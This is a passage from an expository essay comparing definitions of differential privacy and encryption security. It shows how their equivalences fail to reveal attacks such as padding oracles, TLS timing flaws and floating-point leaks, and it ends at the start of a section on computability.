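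Su's proof isn't circular, because it never uses the part of the first axiom that mentions hypothesis testing. It needs only a measure that compares the output distributions on neighbouring datasets and that processing can't increase. Someone could accept both requirements without ever having thought about tests and would still end up with trade-off functions. Su's result therefore supports testing as the right language for this kind of privacy better than the equivalence theorem does. It doesn't determine which trade-off function to require, and it assumes that privacy should be defined by comparing neighbouring datasets.

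Both forms of differential privacy considered here resemble indistinguishability, since they concern whether an observer can tell two cases apart. A counterpart to semantic security would have to describe what an observer can learn about a person from the output, which the testing theorem does not do.

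## Other definitions of differential privacy, and which of them agree

In 1977, five years before Goldwasser and Micali set out their goal for encryption, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a similar one for databases. A reader of a published database should learn nothing about any person that couldn't be learned without it. This is semantic security with the database in place of the ciphertext. No useful database can achieve this, so later definitions all require something weaker, though not all the same thing.

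### Why Dalenius's goal is impossible

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor's standard example concerns the height of Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose a reader knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If the reader then learns from a database that this average is 66 inches, they can work out that Gross is 64 inches tall. This is a breach by Dalenius's standard, even if Gross isn't in the database.

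The general argument uses the published statistic as the key of a one-time pad. Suppose the secret is a digit, say 8, and the database will publish a count whose last digit nobody can predict. Someone who knows the secret and the count adds the secret to the count's last digit, keeps only the last digit of the sum, and gives the result to the reader as a hint. If the count is 523, the hint is 1, because 8 + 3 = 11. The reader learns nothing about the secret from the hint alone. Once the count is published, the reader subtracts 3 from the hint, modulo 10, and recovers the 8. Dwork and Naor extend this to noisy answers by adding error correction to the hint. Their argument works whenever readers learn something from the publication that they couldn't have predicted.

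The argument does not apply to encryption because the intended receiver has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. With a public database, the intended reader and the adversary may be the same person, so anything the reader learns from it can also let the adversary decode a hint.

Allowing beliefs to change only very little doesn't help much. A condition called information privacy limits how far any output can move a reader's beliefs about the data. According to *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015), a survey of ways to measure privacy, ε-information privacy implies 2ε-differential privacy, but it also limits the leakage to ε/ln 2 bits. At ε = 0.1 this is about 0.14 bits, much less than the one bit that a yes-or-no answer can carry.

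Kifer and colleagues call Dalenius's comparison *prior-to-posterior*, because it compares what a reader believes after the publication with what the reader believed before. Differential privacy instead uses a *posterior-to-posterior* comparison, between what the reader can infer from the publication and what the reader could have inferred if one person's record had been replaced beforehand. The disclosure of Gross's height passes this test easily, since one woman's record barely affects a national average.

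### The Bayesian version

Shiva Kasiviswanathan and Adam Smith turned the new comparison into a definition. An observer starts with any beliefs about the whole dataset, sees the output, and updates by Bayes' rule. The observer does this once assuming that the mechanism used the real data, and again assuming that it used the data with Jessie's record replaced by a fixed one. The definition limits how much the two resulting sets of beliefs can differ about any event.

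For δ = 0, this definition is equivalent to differential privacy, with a loss in the parameter. Replacing Jessie's record changes the probability of the output by a factor of at most e^ε under each of two hypotheses about the dataset. The changes may go in opposite directions, so the odds between the hypotheses can differ by a factor of up to e^(2ε). At ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1.22, which can move a probability by at most about five percentage points, for example from 47.5% to 52.5%.

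Now suppose we know only that the beliefs never differ by more than five points, and that an observer thinks two datasets that differ only in Jessie's record are equally likely. Replacing her record makes the datasets identical, so the observer learns nothing from the output and the probability of each stays at 50%. With her real record, the observer's probability for one of the datasets can therefore rise as high as 55%. The odds are then 55 to 45, or about e^0.2, so the five-point limit guarantees only ε = 0.2. Going from differential privacy to the Bayesian limit and back has doubled ε.

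The loss disappears if we consider only observers who already know every other record. For them, differential privacy with δ = 0 is exactly the requirement that no output changes the odds between two possible records by more than a factor of e^ε.

When δ is positive, no limit of this kind can hold for every output, because the mechanism may occasionally publish a whole record and tell the observer everything. Sarwate and colleagues point out that limiting the probability of such an exception to δ is a stronger condition than (ε, δ)-differential privacy. If the probability ratio stays within a factor of e^ε except with probability δ, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private, but the converse is false.

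Randomized response is a counterexample. It answers "yes" with probability 3/4 or 1/4, depending on the dataset, and satisfies the definition with e^ε = 2 and δ = 1/4 because 3/4 = 2 × 1/4 + 1/4. But every answer is three times as likely under one dataset as under the other, so the ratio always exceeds 2, not just with probability 1/4.

Doubling ε gives a usable substitute. Let S be the outputs that are more than e^(2ε) times as likely under D as under its neighbour D′. The definition implies that Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is at most e^(−ε) × Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ, so Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is at most δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). With ε = 0.1 and δ equal to one in a million, an observer's odds on D against D′ move by a factor of more than 1.22 at most about once in 95,000 runs. This bound applies to an observer who knows all the other records. Kasiviswanathan and Smith allowed arbitrary beliefs, but with weaker parameters, and Kifer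 and colleagues still describe the Bayesian results for positive δ as more limited than the testing ones.

### Mutual information

Paul Cuff and Lanqing Yu expressed differential privacy in terms of mutual information, the average amount that learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Their definition limits the information that the output gives about one person's record to someone who already knows all the other records. The limit must hold for every person and every distribution over datasets.

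This constraint is weaker than ε-differential privacy and stronger than the (ε, δ) version. If a mechanism is ε-differentially private, the information is at most ε nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), because it is an average of logarithms of probability ratios, and each logarithm is at most ε. In the other direction, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result relating information to statistical distance, shows that a limit of c nats implies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = √(2c). Randomized response gives at most 0.131 nats about the true answer. Pinsker's inequality then gives δ = 0.51, close to the true value of 0.5, but this result doesn't show that ε is ln 3 when δ = 0.

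Limiting the average information a mechanism reveals doesn't guarantee differential privacy with δ = 0. Suppose a mechanism publishes Jessie's yes-or-no answer with probability one in a million and otherwise publishes nothing. It reveals a millionth of a bit on average, so it meets almost any such limit, but it doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

If Jessie's record is instead a file of ten million random bits, the same mechanism reveals ten bits on average, although δ is still one in a million. So a tiny δ doesn't guarantee that little information leaks when records can be arbitrarily large. This is why Cuff and Yu's equivalence with the (ε, δ) form needs a bound on the number of possible records or the number of possible outputs. Even then, the two definitions are equivalent only in the sense that a strict enough limit under either one guarantees any chosen limit under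 the other.

Cuff and Yu measure the information gained by someone who already knows the other records, and this detail is essential. Suppose everyone in a village has the same answer. Publishing that answer reveals Jessie's answer to a stranger, but Cuff and Yu's measure doesn't count this because someone who already knows her neighbours' answers learns nothing new.

### Correlated records and the causal version

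Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that this leaves people exposed. In one of their examples, Bob lives in a family of ten, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. Someone asks how many are infected, and the mechanism adds noise to the answer.

If the noise follows a Laplace distribution whose density falls by a factor of e^0.5 for each unit of distance from zero, then ε is 0.5, because one record changes the count by 1. The testing theorem then caps the detection rate for a change in one record at 8.2% when the false-alarm rate is 5%. But the true count is either 0 or 10, so an observer who concludes that Bob is infected whenever the noisy count exceeds 4.6 has a detection rate of 96.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

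Kifer and Machanavajjhala concluded that whether differential privacy protects people depends on how the data arose, though its supporters had often claimed otherwise. To limit what an observer can infer about Bob, one has to assume something about how his record relates to the other records.

Michael Tschantz, Shayak Sen and Anupam Datta replied that the definition limits the causal effect of Bob's record on the output, not the correlation between them. Suppose someone changes Bob's record to "healthy" before the mechanism runs and leaves his family's records alone. The count is now 0 or 9, and the same test still detects the infection 94.4% of the time. Bob's own record adds about two percentage points to the detection rate, and the rest comes from his relatives' records.

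This version is equivalent to the original definition, with the same ε and δ. Setting Bob's record to a chosen value doesn't change the distribution of the other records. The probability of any set of outputs is then an average over that distribution. The differential privacy inequality holds for each possible value of the other records, so it also holds for the average. Conversely, when the distribution makes the other records certain, this version's requirement is the original inequality.

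Observing Bob's record is different from setting it. If we observe that Bob is infected, we also learn that his family is, which changes the distribution of the other records. If the records are independent, this can't happen, and the two readings agree.

The causal account explains what the theorem guarantees, but it doesn't make Bob any safer. He also has little reason to withhold his record, because withholding it wouldn't protect him. The family could protect itself by withholding all ten records. A definition that treats the whole family as one record would require ten times as much noise for the same ε, and the detection rate would fall to 8.2%. Whether the unit should be a person or a family depends on whose secret the infection is, which the equivalence doesn't determine.

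Kifer and Machanavajjhala, who posed the correlation problem, later explained differential privacy in the causal terms their critics preferred, at least for the census. In the 2022 census paper, they and their colleagues count an unwanted inference as a privacy breach only if the inclusion of the person's own information caused it.

The choice of neighbours can change ε by more than a factor of two, even for a single person. Chaudhuri and Courtade (2025), in *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand*, note that a guarantee for replacing a record doesn't generally imply one for adding or removing a record. A mechanism that publishes the exact size of the dataset has ε = 0 for replacement, since replacing a record never changes the size, but it has no finite ε for removal.

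They found a more serious problem in systems where each person chooses a value of ε. The usual definition considers changes to a person's data while keeping that person's choice fixed, so it would allow a mechanism to publish everyone's choices. But if people with very high or low body weight tend to demand more privacy, the choices reveal something about weight. Chaudhuri and Courtade instead define privacy by adding or removing a person's data and choice together.

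### Observers who know less

Other researchers object that differential privacy assumes the adversary knows too much. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) says that in many real situations it is much too pessimistic to suppose that the adversary knows the whole database except one entry. Alternatives such as noiseless privacy and distributional differential privacy assume the adversary has only partial knowledge, so uncertainty about the other records provides some of the protection that would otherwise come from added noise.

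These definitions are not equivalent to the original. Suppose a database holds one fair coin flip for each of a million people, and its curator publishes the exact number of heads. To an observer who knows none of the results, the count has a standard deviation of 500, and one person's result changes it by 1. Telling whether Jessie's coin landed heads is about as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with μ = 0.002, which is excellent privacy by the standard of the previous section. If the observer knows all but about 100 of the results, μ rises to 0.2. An observer who knows everyone else's result can work out Jessie's exactly, so the mechanism fails differential privacy for every ε when δ = 0.

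The weaker assumption makes it dangerous to answer repeated questions. The number of heads in the database and the number of heads among everyone except Jessie are each safe to tell the observer who knows nothing, but subtracting one from the other gives Jessie's result. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* addresses this by splitting the records at random into parts and answering different queries from different parts.

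### Rényi differential privacy

The variants considered so far disagree about what the observer knows or what counts as one record. Rényi differential privacy keeps the original neighbours and the same all-knowing observer, and changes only how it measures the difference between two output distributions. For distributions P and Q and a chosen order α greater than 1, the measure is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ Q(y) × (P(y)/Q(y))^α,

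where the sum runs over all outputs y. The definition requires this to be at most ρ for every neighbouring pair. It is popular for training neural networks because the values of ρ from successive releases simply add up, whereas computing the exact (ε, δ) guarantee for many releases can be intractable.

Balle and colleagues found no equivalent testing form for this measure, because a test loses information by sorting the outputs into only two categories. For the measure behind (ε, δ), nothing is lost if we put every output for which P exceeds e^ε × Q into one category and the rest into the other, since the total excess stays the same.

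Sorting the outputs into two groups can lower the Rényi measure, however the groups are chosen. Suppose there are three outputs, each with probability 1/3 under P, and with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 under Q. With α = 2, the measure is about 0.308. Merging any two of the outputs lowers it to at most about 0.260. If the limit ρ is 0.28, every two-way test on P and Q stays within the limit, but P and Q themselves exceed it.

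The loss occurs because merging outputs averages their probability ratios. For any power above 1, averaging unequal ratios and then raising the result to that power gives a smaller number than raising each ratio to the power first and then averaging. Allowing tests with three answers wouldn't help in general, because a fourth output with its own ratio would cause the same problem. Balle and his co-authors proved that no finite number of answers is enough.

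This is consistent with Su's result that any reasonable measure depends only on the trade-off function, because the Rényi measure can be computed from the whole trade-off function. But there is no fixed region of error rates such that a mechanism meets the definition whenever every test stays inside it. A mechanism can be weaker than another at one false-alarm rate and make up for it by being stronger at another.

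Rényi differential privacy implies the (ε, δ) form, but the conversion loses precision. For the noisy count of 52-year-old women from the previous section, with a standard deviation of 2 and δ at about 0.000009, the true ε is 2. Ilya Mironov's original conversion rule gives 2.5 with the best choice of α. Balle and his co-authors improved this to 2.2 by comparing the regions that two-way tests allow.

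When δ is positive, (ε, δ)-differential privacy does not imply Rényi differential privacy. The Rényi divergence is infinite if an output is possible under D and impossible under D′. A mechanism that publishes one random record therefore fails Rényi differential privacy at every setting, but it satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with δ = 1/n. This disagreement may favour the Rényi definition, since many people would want a definition to reject such a mechanism.

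### Observers with limited computing power

Real software takes its noise from a pseudorandom generator. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and check whether it would turn D or D′ into the published output, so such software isn't strictly differentially private. This is one reason Mironov, Pandey and colleagues, in *Computational Differential Privacy*, relaxed the definition to cover only efficient observers.

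A larger benefit comes when people don't trust a central organization with their data. If each of n people adds noise before sending anything, the error in a published sum is at least of order √n/ε, compared with 1/ε when a trusted curator adds the noise once. For a million people, that is a thousand times as much error. Cryptographic protocols let the participants imitate the trusted curator, but in general they are secure only against adversaries with limited computing power.

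The relaxation can follow either pattern from encryption. The indistinguishability version keeps the original inequality, with a negligible δ, but applies it only to tests an efficient algorithm can carry out. The simulation version requires a single mechanism that is truly ε-differentially private and whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from those of the real mechanism. This mechanism, called the simulator, doesn't have to be efficient.

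The δ in the indistinguishability version can't be zero, because the relaxed definition would then be ordinary ε-differential privacy again. An adversary may be a circuit with one particular output r built in, which returns 1 only when its input is r. If the inequality holds without δ for every such circuit, it holds for every individual output, and summing over the outputs in any set gives the inequality for that set.

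Mironov and colleagues proved that the simulation version implies the indistinguishability version, but they proved only a weaker form of the converse. If a mechanism meets the indistinguishability version and ε grows no faster than the logarithm of the security parameter, then for each neighbouring pair of datasets there are two substitute distributions that satisfy the ε inequality and look the same as the real outputs to any efficient observer. The substitutes may depend on the pair, so D may have one substitute when paired with D′ and a different one when paired with another neighbour. The simulation version requires one substitute for each dataset that works with all its neighbours.

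For fourteen years, nobody knew whether the pairwise substitutes could always be combined. Goldreich had found that in encryption it made no difference whether one simulator was used for all cases or a different one for each. *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Ilango and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that it does make a difference in differential privacy.

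The counterexample uses a task whose answer is a small program. The dataset is a string of n bits, and the mechanism must publish a program that accepts the dataset and rejects every string that differs from it in more than n^0.9 places. An observer with unlimited time can search for a string that the program accepts, which will be almost a copy of the dataset. So no truly differentially private mechanism can do the task with useful parameters. An efficient observer can't search all 2ⁿ strings. If the program is also *obfuscated*, meaning scrambled so that reading it is no more useful than running it, the observer can only try a few inputs.

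Ghazi and his co-authors made the proof work by restricting the task to strings with a particular hash value, which limits how many relevant inputs an efficient observer can produce. They also added a proof that the program behaves as required, so that anyone can check a solution efficiently. Their mechanism for the finished task meets the indistinguishability version with constant ε and almost always succeeds, but no truly differentially private mechanism, however slow, succeeds with constant probability if ε is constant and δ is 1/n²⁷.

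This also separates the two computational definitions. Suppose the mechanism had a simulator of the required kind. The simulator would succeed at the task almost as often as the mechanism does, because otherwise an efficient check of the solutions would distinguish the two. It would then be a truly private mechanism for the task, but no such mechanism exists.

The result rests on three cryptographic assumptions that Ghazi and his co-authors call strong but plausible. *SoK* (Meisingseth and Rechberger, 2025) lists as open problems what the weakest sufficient assumption is and whether a more natural task would suffice. Natural tasks are hard to use because, as Adam Groce, Jonathan Katz and Arkady Yerukhimovich showed earlier in *Limits of Computational Differential Privacy*, limiting the observer's computing power gains nothing over ordinary differential privacy for many statistical tasks with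 only a few numbers in the output.

Two definitions can also agree about which tasks are possible while disagreeing about which mechanisms are private. Meisingseth and Rechberger treat these as separate kinds of relation. *Computationally Differentially Private Inner Product Protocols Imply Oblivious Transfer* (2025) studies a task in which two parties each hold a list of numbers and want to estimate the sum of the products of matching entries. Any sufficiently accurate protocol that meets even the weaker, indistinguishability version can be used to build oblivious transfer, which lets two parties compute anything jointly without showing each other their inputs. The parties can then use oblivious transfer to build a protocol for the same task that meets the simulation version, so at that level of accuracy the task is possible under both definitions or neither.

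### Whether hundreds of variants count against the definition

A 2020 survey by Damien Desfontaines and Balázs Pejó covers hundreds of variants of differential privacy. It sorts them by seven things a variant can change, including what counts as a neighbour, how to measure the difference between outputs, what the observer already knows, and how much computing power the observer has.

The number of definitions alone is weak evidence against a single right notion. Changes of different kinds can be combined, so seven independent choices with three options each would give 2,187 definitions. The count also depends on what counts as a new definition. Meisingseth and Rechberger don't treat a different choice of neighbours as a new definition, and they admit that their rule for deciding such cases is informal.

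Many of the variants also share a purpose and differ only in convenience, so someone could use several and still hold a single view of what privacy is. Kifer and colleagues use six in their account of the 2020 US census. They argue that all six are needed because some have parameters that are easy to explain, others support Bayesian conclusions, and others make it easier to calculate the total privacy loss over many releases.

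The variants that change the observer's knowledge or the choice of neighbours are harder to dismiss, because they reflect disagreement about what privacy requires. One person may want to hide Bob's infection from an observer who understands the disease, while another wants to hide only the effect of Bob's record. They would disagree about whether a noisy count of infections in his family protects his privacy, even if they used the same ε. The Bayesian, mutual-information and causal versions agree with differential privacy, exactly or nearly so, because each varies one record and either holds the others fixed or leaves their distribution unchanged. Their agreement therefore gives someone who rejects that comparison no new reason to accept it.

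## Attacks that the agreed definitions did not cover

Semantic security and indistinguishability define the adversary's goal differently, but both give the adversary the same information and capabilities. Neither definition covers attacks that use anything else, and their equivalence does not reveal this gap.

### Messages that depend on the key

In both definitions, the choice of message can't depend on the secret key. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan saw that this was a real restriction and excluded sending the decryption key itself as a message. Black, Rogaway and Shrimpton (2002), in *Encryption-Scheme Security in the Presence of Key-Dependent Messages*, credit Goldwasser and Micali with noticing the problem first.

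A small change to any secure private-key scheme makes it unsafe for encrypting its own key. The new encryption algorithm checks whether the message is the key. If not, it outputs a 0 followed by the ordinary ciphertext. If so, it outputs a 1 followed by the key, unencrypted. An adversary who doesn't know the key has almost no chance of submitting it as a message, so the new scheme still meets the standard definition. But if a user encrypts the key even once, anyone who sees the result can read the key and decrypt every other message encrypted with it.

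Some ordinary schemes also fail when the message depends on the key. In counter mode, the sender generates a pad from the key and a counter, then XORs the message with it. If the counter always starts at the same value, the first pad P depends only on the key K. The message P ⊕ K then also depends only on K, and its encryption is P ⊕ P ⊕ K, which equals K.

Black and colleagues acknowledge that well-designed protocols rarely encrypt their own keys. But some backup programs encrypt an entire disk, including the key stored on it, and one anonymous credential system deliberately encrypts keys under each other. Many protocol designers also think of encryption as a sealed box, so they see nothing wrong with encrypting a key under itself. Black and colleagues thought cryptographers should look for a definition that guarantees this is safe instead of telling designers not to do it.

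In the definition of key-dependent message security, the adversary submits a function g of the secret keys without seeing the keys. It receives either an encryption of g's output or an encryption of equally many zeros, and has to tell which. This definition is strictly stronger than the standard one. A simple scheme meets it in an idealized model where a hash function H behaves like a perfectly random function. To encrypt M under key K, the sender picks a fresh random string R and sends R together with H(K, R) ⊕ M. The sender picks R after the message is fixed, so nobody can tailor the message to the pad H(K, R). With k-bit keys and q requests in total, the adversary's advantage is at most q²/2ᵏ⁻². For 128-bit keys and 2⁴⁰ requests, that is 2⁻⁴⁶.

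### Message length

Even this stronger definition lets a ciphertext reveal the length of the message, so g's output must have the same length whatever the keys are. Otherwise, the adversary could choose a g that outputs one bit if the first bit of the key is 1 and two bits if it is 0. The length of the ciphertext would then reveal that bit, and the adversary could learn the other bits of the key in the same way.

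Both standard definitions allow an encryption scheme to reveal the length of a message. If people vote by encrypting the word "yes" or "no" one letter at a time, anyone can tell the votes apart by length, but the scheme can still satisfy both definitions. The two definitions would not be equivalent if only one of them made this exception.

The definitions deliberately leave out hiding message length, because every scheme leaks something about it. A system can still hide length differences up to a limit by adding padding, for example by padding every vote to three letters. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, allowed extra padding for this purpose. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton wrote a definition of authenticated encryption that includes hiding length, and proved under certain assumptions that TLS 1.1 satisfied it. By then, however, there were known attacks on TLS that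 exploited its padding.

### Error messages

Many ciphers work on blocks of a fixed size, so the sender has to pad the last block. A common rule is to add n bytes that each have the value n, so a message three bytes short of a full block ends in 3, 3, 3. The receiver decrypts the message and often reports an error if the padding is wrong. Vaudenay showed in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) that an attacker can use these reports to decrypt messages.

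The attack works on cipher block chaining (CBC), which XORs each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. To decrypt a block y, the receiver runs the cipher backwards to get an intermediate block a, then XORs a with the previous ciphertext block. The attacker doesn't know a, but can send the server any block r followed by y. The server computes a ⊕ r, and its response reveals whether the result ends in valid padding.

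The attacker tries different values for the last byte of r until the server accepts one. The result then most likely ends in a single 1, and a few more requests can rule out the alternatives. If the server accepts when the last byte of r is 76, the last byte of a must be 76 ⊕ 1 = 77. If the real previous ciphertext block ended in 12, the last byte of the message block is 77 ⊕ 12 = 65, the code for A. To find the byte before it, the attacker sets the last byte of r to 77 ⊕ 2 = 79, so that the result ends in 2, and varies the second-last byte until the server accepts the ending 2, 2. Each byte takes about 128 tries on average, so an eight-byte block takes about 1,024.

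Properly used, CBC meets both standard definitions against an eavesdropper. It doesn't meet the chosen-ciphertext versions, in which the adversary can request whole decryptions and so doesn't need error messages. Changing the mode of encryption didn't necessarily help. One variant had a proof of security against adversaries who can choose messages to be encrypted, but the attack recovered part of its secret key. Vaudenay noted that this didn't contradict the proof, because the proof's model didn't include error messages.

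David Wagner showed that adding a hash of the padded message before encryption isn't enough either. Suppose an attacker can get a sender to append chosen text to a secret x. The attacker guesses that x is g and has the sender append some text y, followed by the hash of g and y together. The attacker then removes everything in the ciphertext after that hash. If the receiver accepts the shortened message, the guess was right.

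Vaudenay therefore proposed that the receiver check that a message is authentic before looking at its padding. Black and Urtubia (2002), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, argued for changing the definition too, so that the "proper" notion of privacy would require both semantic security and integrity of ciphertexts. Integrity of ciphertexts means that an attacker can't create new ciphertexts that the receiver will accept. Definitions of authenticated encryption had existed since 2000. Rogaway thinks they took so long to appear because people assumed they could simply combine a private scheme with an authentic one, and didn't notice that the combination needed its own definition.

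TLS already authenticated its messages, but it added the padding afterwards, so the server had to check the padding first. The server returned different errors for bad padding and failed authentication. A padding error ended the session, which made the attack harder, but a version of TLS for mobile phones sent the error as an unencrypted warning and could keep the session open.

### Proofs and attacks on TLS

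In 2001 Krawczyk proved that authenticating a message and then encrypting it with CBC was secure. His model omitted padding and assumed that every packet began with a new random block for the first XOR. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, describe what followed as a cycle in which researchers proved a model of TLS secure, attackers used something the model left out, and both the protocol and the model changed.

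Both simplifications mattered. In 2003 Canvel, Hiltgen, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux attacked TLS by finding out, perhaps from the server's response time, whether the padding or the authentication check had failed. OpenSSL, a widely used TLS implementation, responded by running the authentication check even when the padding was wrong, so that both failures took nearly the same time.

The other attack works because TLS 1.0 used the last ciphertext block of one packet as the starting block of the next, so an attacker knew the starting block in advance. Suppose the starting block will be v, and the attacker wants to test whether an earlier message block, encrypted after ciphertext block u, was g. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt v ⊕ u ⊕ g. Encryption first XORs this block with v, so the cipher receives u ⊕ g. Its output matches the ciphertext of the earlier message block exactly when the guess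 is right. An email described the weakness in February 2002, but Duong and Rizzo's practical attack on web browsers did not come until 2011.

TLS 1.1 kept CBC and tried to hide why decryption failed, but decryption still took slightly longer when the padding was wrong. The 2011 proof by Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton assumed that an attacker couldn't tell one kind of failure from another, and they warned that the proof might not apply if the attacker could. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson used this timing difference to attack the same protocol. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, replaced CBC with another mode.

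### When the program differs from the proof

Proofs about differential privacy usually treat noise as a real number, but computers normally approximate it in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that this approximation breaks the privacy guarantee for the textbook way of adding Laplace noise, because some outputs are possible with one dataset and impossible with its neighbour.

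Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, so it rounds the noise before adding it to the true count, which is 0 or 1. If the count is 0 and the noise is 0.0123, the output is 0.0123. If the count is 1, the same output would require noise of −0.9877, which has four digits. The nearest available value, −0.988, gives 0.012 instead. Anyone who sees 0.0123 therefore knows that the count was 0.

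With noise meant to give ε = 0.5, a count of 0 produces a telltale output in about 4% of runs, so the program can't satisfy the definition for any ε unless δ is at least about 0.04. Real computers keep about 16 digits, but they store small numbers more finely than large ones, so the last digits can still reveal the data. Mironov's repair limits the range of the answer and rounds it to a coarser grid, which removes those digits.

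The proof was about a different mechanism from the one the computer ran. The definition was not at fault, since the program violates both its original form and its testing form, and a test that examined the last digits would detect the failure.

Bluetooth had a similar problem. Two devices agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, and their owner then compares six-digit codes to check that nobody has tampered with the points. As Koblitz and Menezes explain, Lindell's 2009 security proof assumed that the codes were calculated from both coordinates of each point, but the real protocol used only the first. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker could replace the second coordinate of both points with 0 without changing the codes. A quarter of the time, both devices then ended up with a key the attacker knew.

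### What one record contains

A correct differentially private program can still protect the wrong thing, because somebody has to decide what counts as one record. If a phone keyboard learns from people's messages, a record could be one message or everything a person has typed. Suppose ε is 0.1 for each message and δ is 0. For someone who has sent 100 messages, the guarantee for all of them together weakens to ε = 10. The theorem then guarantees an equal error rate of only about one in 22,000, compared with 47.5% for a single message. Even a guarantee for everything a person has typed doesn't cover what other people's records reveal about them, as with Bob's family.

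Cyffers argues that choices like this deserve more scrutiny than the exact value of ε. *Label differential privacy* protects only the label, which is the value a model learns to predict, such as whether a patient has a serious disease. It treats the patient's other health data as public, but if the model predicts the disease well from that data, the data must reveal a lot about it. Developers can also report a small ε by training a model mostly on public data and counting only the final training on private data. If the public data contains copies of private records, the reported ε leaves out what the model learned from those copies.

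The choice of observer matters just as much. When many people train a model together, each can add noise to what they send to a central server. If 10,000 people each have ε = 8 against the server, ε is roughly 0.08 against someone who sees only the combined result. The noise is the same, but relying on the smaller number requires everyone to trust the server.

### Large values of ε

Any finite ε gives a formally valid differential privacy guarantee, however weak. At ε = 16, a mechanism can answer a yes-or-no question and be wrong only about once in nine million times. Cyffers cites researchers who found that Apple's first deployment of differential privacy allowed an ε of 16 per day, although Apple had advertised a value of 1. Adding the daily values gives 112 after a week.

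A large ε may only mean that the proof is loose, so it doesn't prove that a mechanism is unsafe. But someone deciding whether to share their data can't rely on a guarantee that would permit almost complete disclosure. Critics sometimes treat the difficulty of choosing ε as a reason to prefer other methods.

Cyffers replies that the difficulty comes from judging privacy risks in context, which any rigorous method has to do. A method without an ε may look easier to understand only because it gives no comparable guarantee. Cyffers recommends paying attention to the order of magnitude of ε and using it to compare algorithms. If every algorithm for a task needs a large ε, researchers may not have found a good enough one yet. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, a private method with ε = 8 reached 39.2% accuracy, compared with about 90% for ordinary training. A task may also require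 a large ε because its goal is to learn the private information itself, as when a model predicts which advertisements a particular person will click.

This is a good reason not to abandon differential privacy for methods with no guarantee, but it doesn't make ε = 16 reassuring. Cyffers accepts that people may have to use algorithms with a large ε, but says they shouldn't then claim full privacy guarantees. The testing form helps because an error rate of one in nine million is easier to judge than the number 16, though it can't determine which error rate is acceptable.

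### Koblitz and Menezes against Rogaway

In *Another Look at Security Definitions*, Koblitz and Menezes (2011) criticized cryptographic definitions more generally. They found "a surprising amount of uncertainty" about which definitions were right, and argued that even elegant ones overlook many kinds of attack. Some cryptographers did not welcome the criticism. The journal version (Koblitz and Menezes, 2013) was published even though both referees wrote very unfavourable reports.

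The standard security definition for digital signatures, which dates from 1984, requires that nobody can forge a signature on a new message. It doesn't rule out someone creating a new key that also fits an existing signature. Suppose Alice signs her lottery number and wins. Before she collects the money, Bob creates a key under which her signature looks like his, and claims the prize. In 2015 someone found an attack of this kind on a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The attack would have let an attacker obtain a valid certificate for any website, but the designers fixed the protocol before releasing it. *Seems Legit* (Jackson, Cremers and colleagues, 2019) warns that the standard definition doesn't guarantee properties that protocol designers might expect.

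Koblitz and Menezes say that proofs can rule out whole categories of attack, but they think it hopeless to model everything a physical device might leak. Some definitions assume, for example, that an attacker learns at most half the bits of a key, and nobody can be sure that real attackers will stay within that limit. Koblitz and Menezes recommend precautions that the proof doesn't require. If signers had to include their public key in every message and receivers had to check it, the usual form of the lottery attack would fail.

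Rogaway had conceded much of this in 2004, while defending proofs that idealize hash functions. He wrote that definitions "always embed a model", and that even the standard model ignores that real computers take time, use power and leak radiation. He saw this as a normal limitation of science, where models with false assumptions often work anyway. Definitions can also help people find attacks. When the US National Security Agency proposed an authenticated encryption scheme, Rogaway broke it in less than a day. He attributed this to understanding the definition it was supposed to meet.

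Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, says that people invent definitions rather than discover them. In the late 1990s he helped adapt Goldwasser and Micali's definition to private-key encryption, and saw only one reasonable way to do it. He now prefers a form of authenticated encryption, partly because designers kept assuming that encryption protected more than it did.

Both sides therefore accept that a definition can miss real attacks. Rogaway's reply is convincing where a better definition solved the problem, as with authenticated encryption. It is less convincing for TLS, where a new proof left out the timing difference that the next attack used. Users who had heard only that the protocol was proven secure couldn't have known how much the proof depended on that omission.

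### What an equivalence proof can reveal

An equivalence proof can reveal a flaw that only one of the definitions has. The scheme that exposed the all-zero message and the bad functional encryption scheme each met one definition but violated another, which showed people where to look for the flaw.

A proof that two definitions are equivalent can't reveal a mismatch between the security proof and the program, because neither definition includes the program. It also can't reveal an omission that both definitions share. If neither game includes error messages, the reduction never has to supply one, and the equivalence proof still holds.

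Semantic security and indistinguishability are equivalent in both the eavesdropping version and the chosen-ciphertext version, but only the chosen-ciphertext version covers the padding attack. Because the equivalence holds in both, the designers of a web server couldn't have used it to decide which version they needed.

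## When agreement between definitions is evidence

Before Micali and colleagues, logicians in the 1930s treated agreement between definitions as evidence when they wanted a mathematical definition of "computable". Chen (2026), in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*, uses the term *confluence argument* for reasoning that treats the equivalence of several definitions as evidence for a further claim. Often the further claim is that the definitions are correct, and computability is the standard example.

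### Church's argument and Gödel's doubts

The informal notion was an *effective method*, a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without any insight, as in long multiplication. David Hilbert had asked for an effective method of deciding which formulas of logic are provable. To prove that none exists, somebody had to define "effective method" formally.

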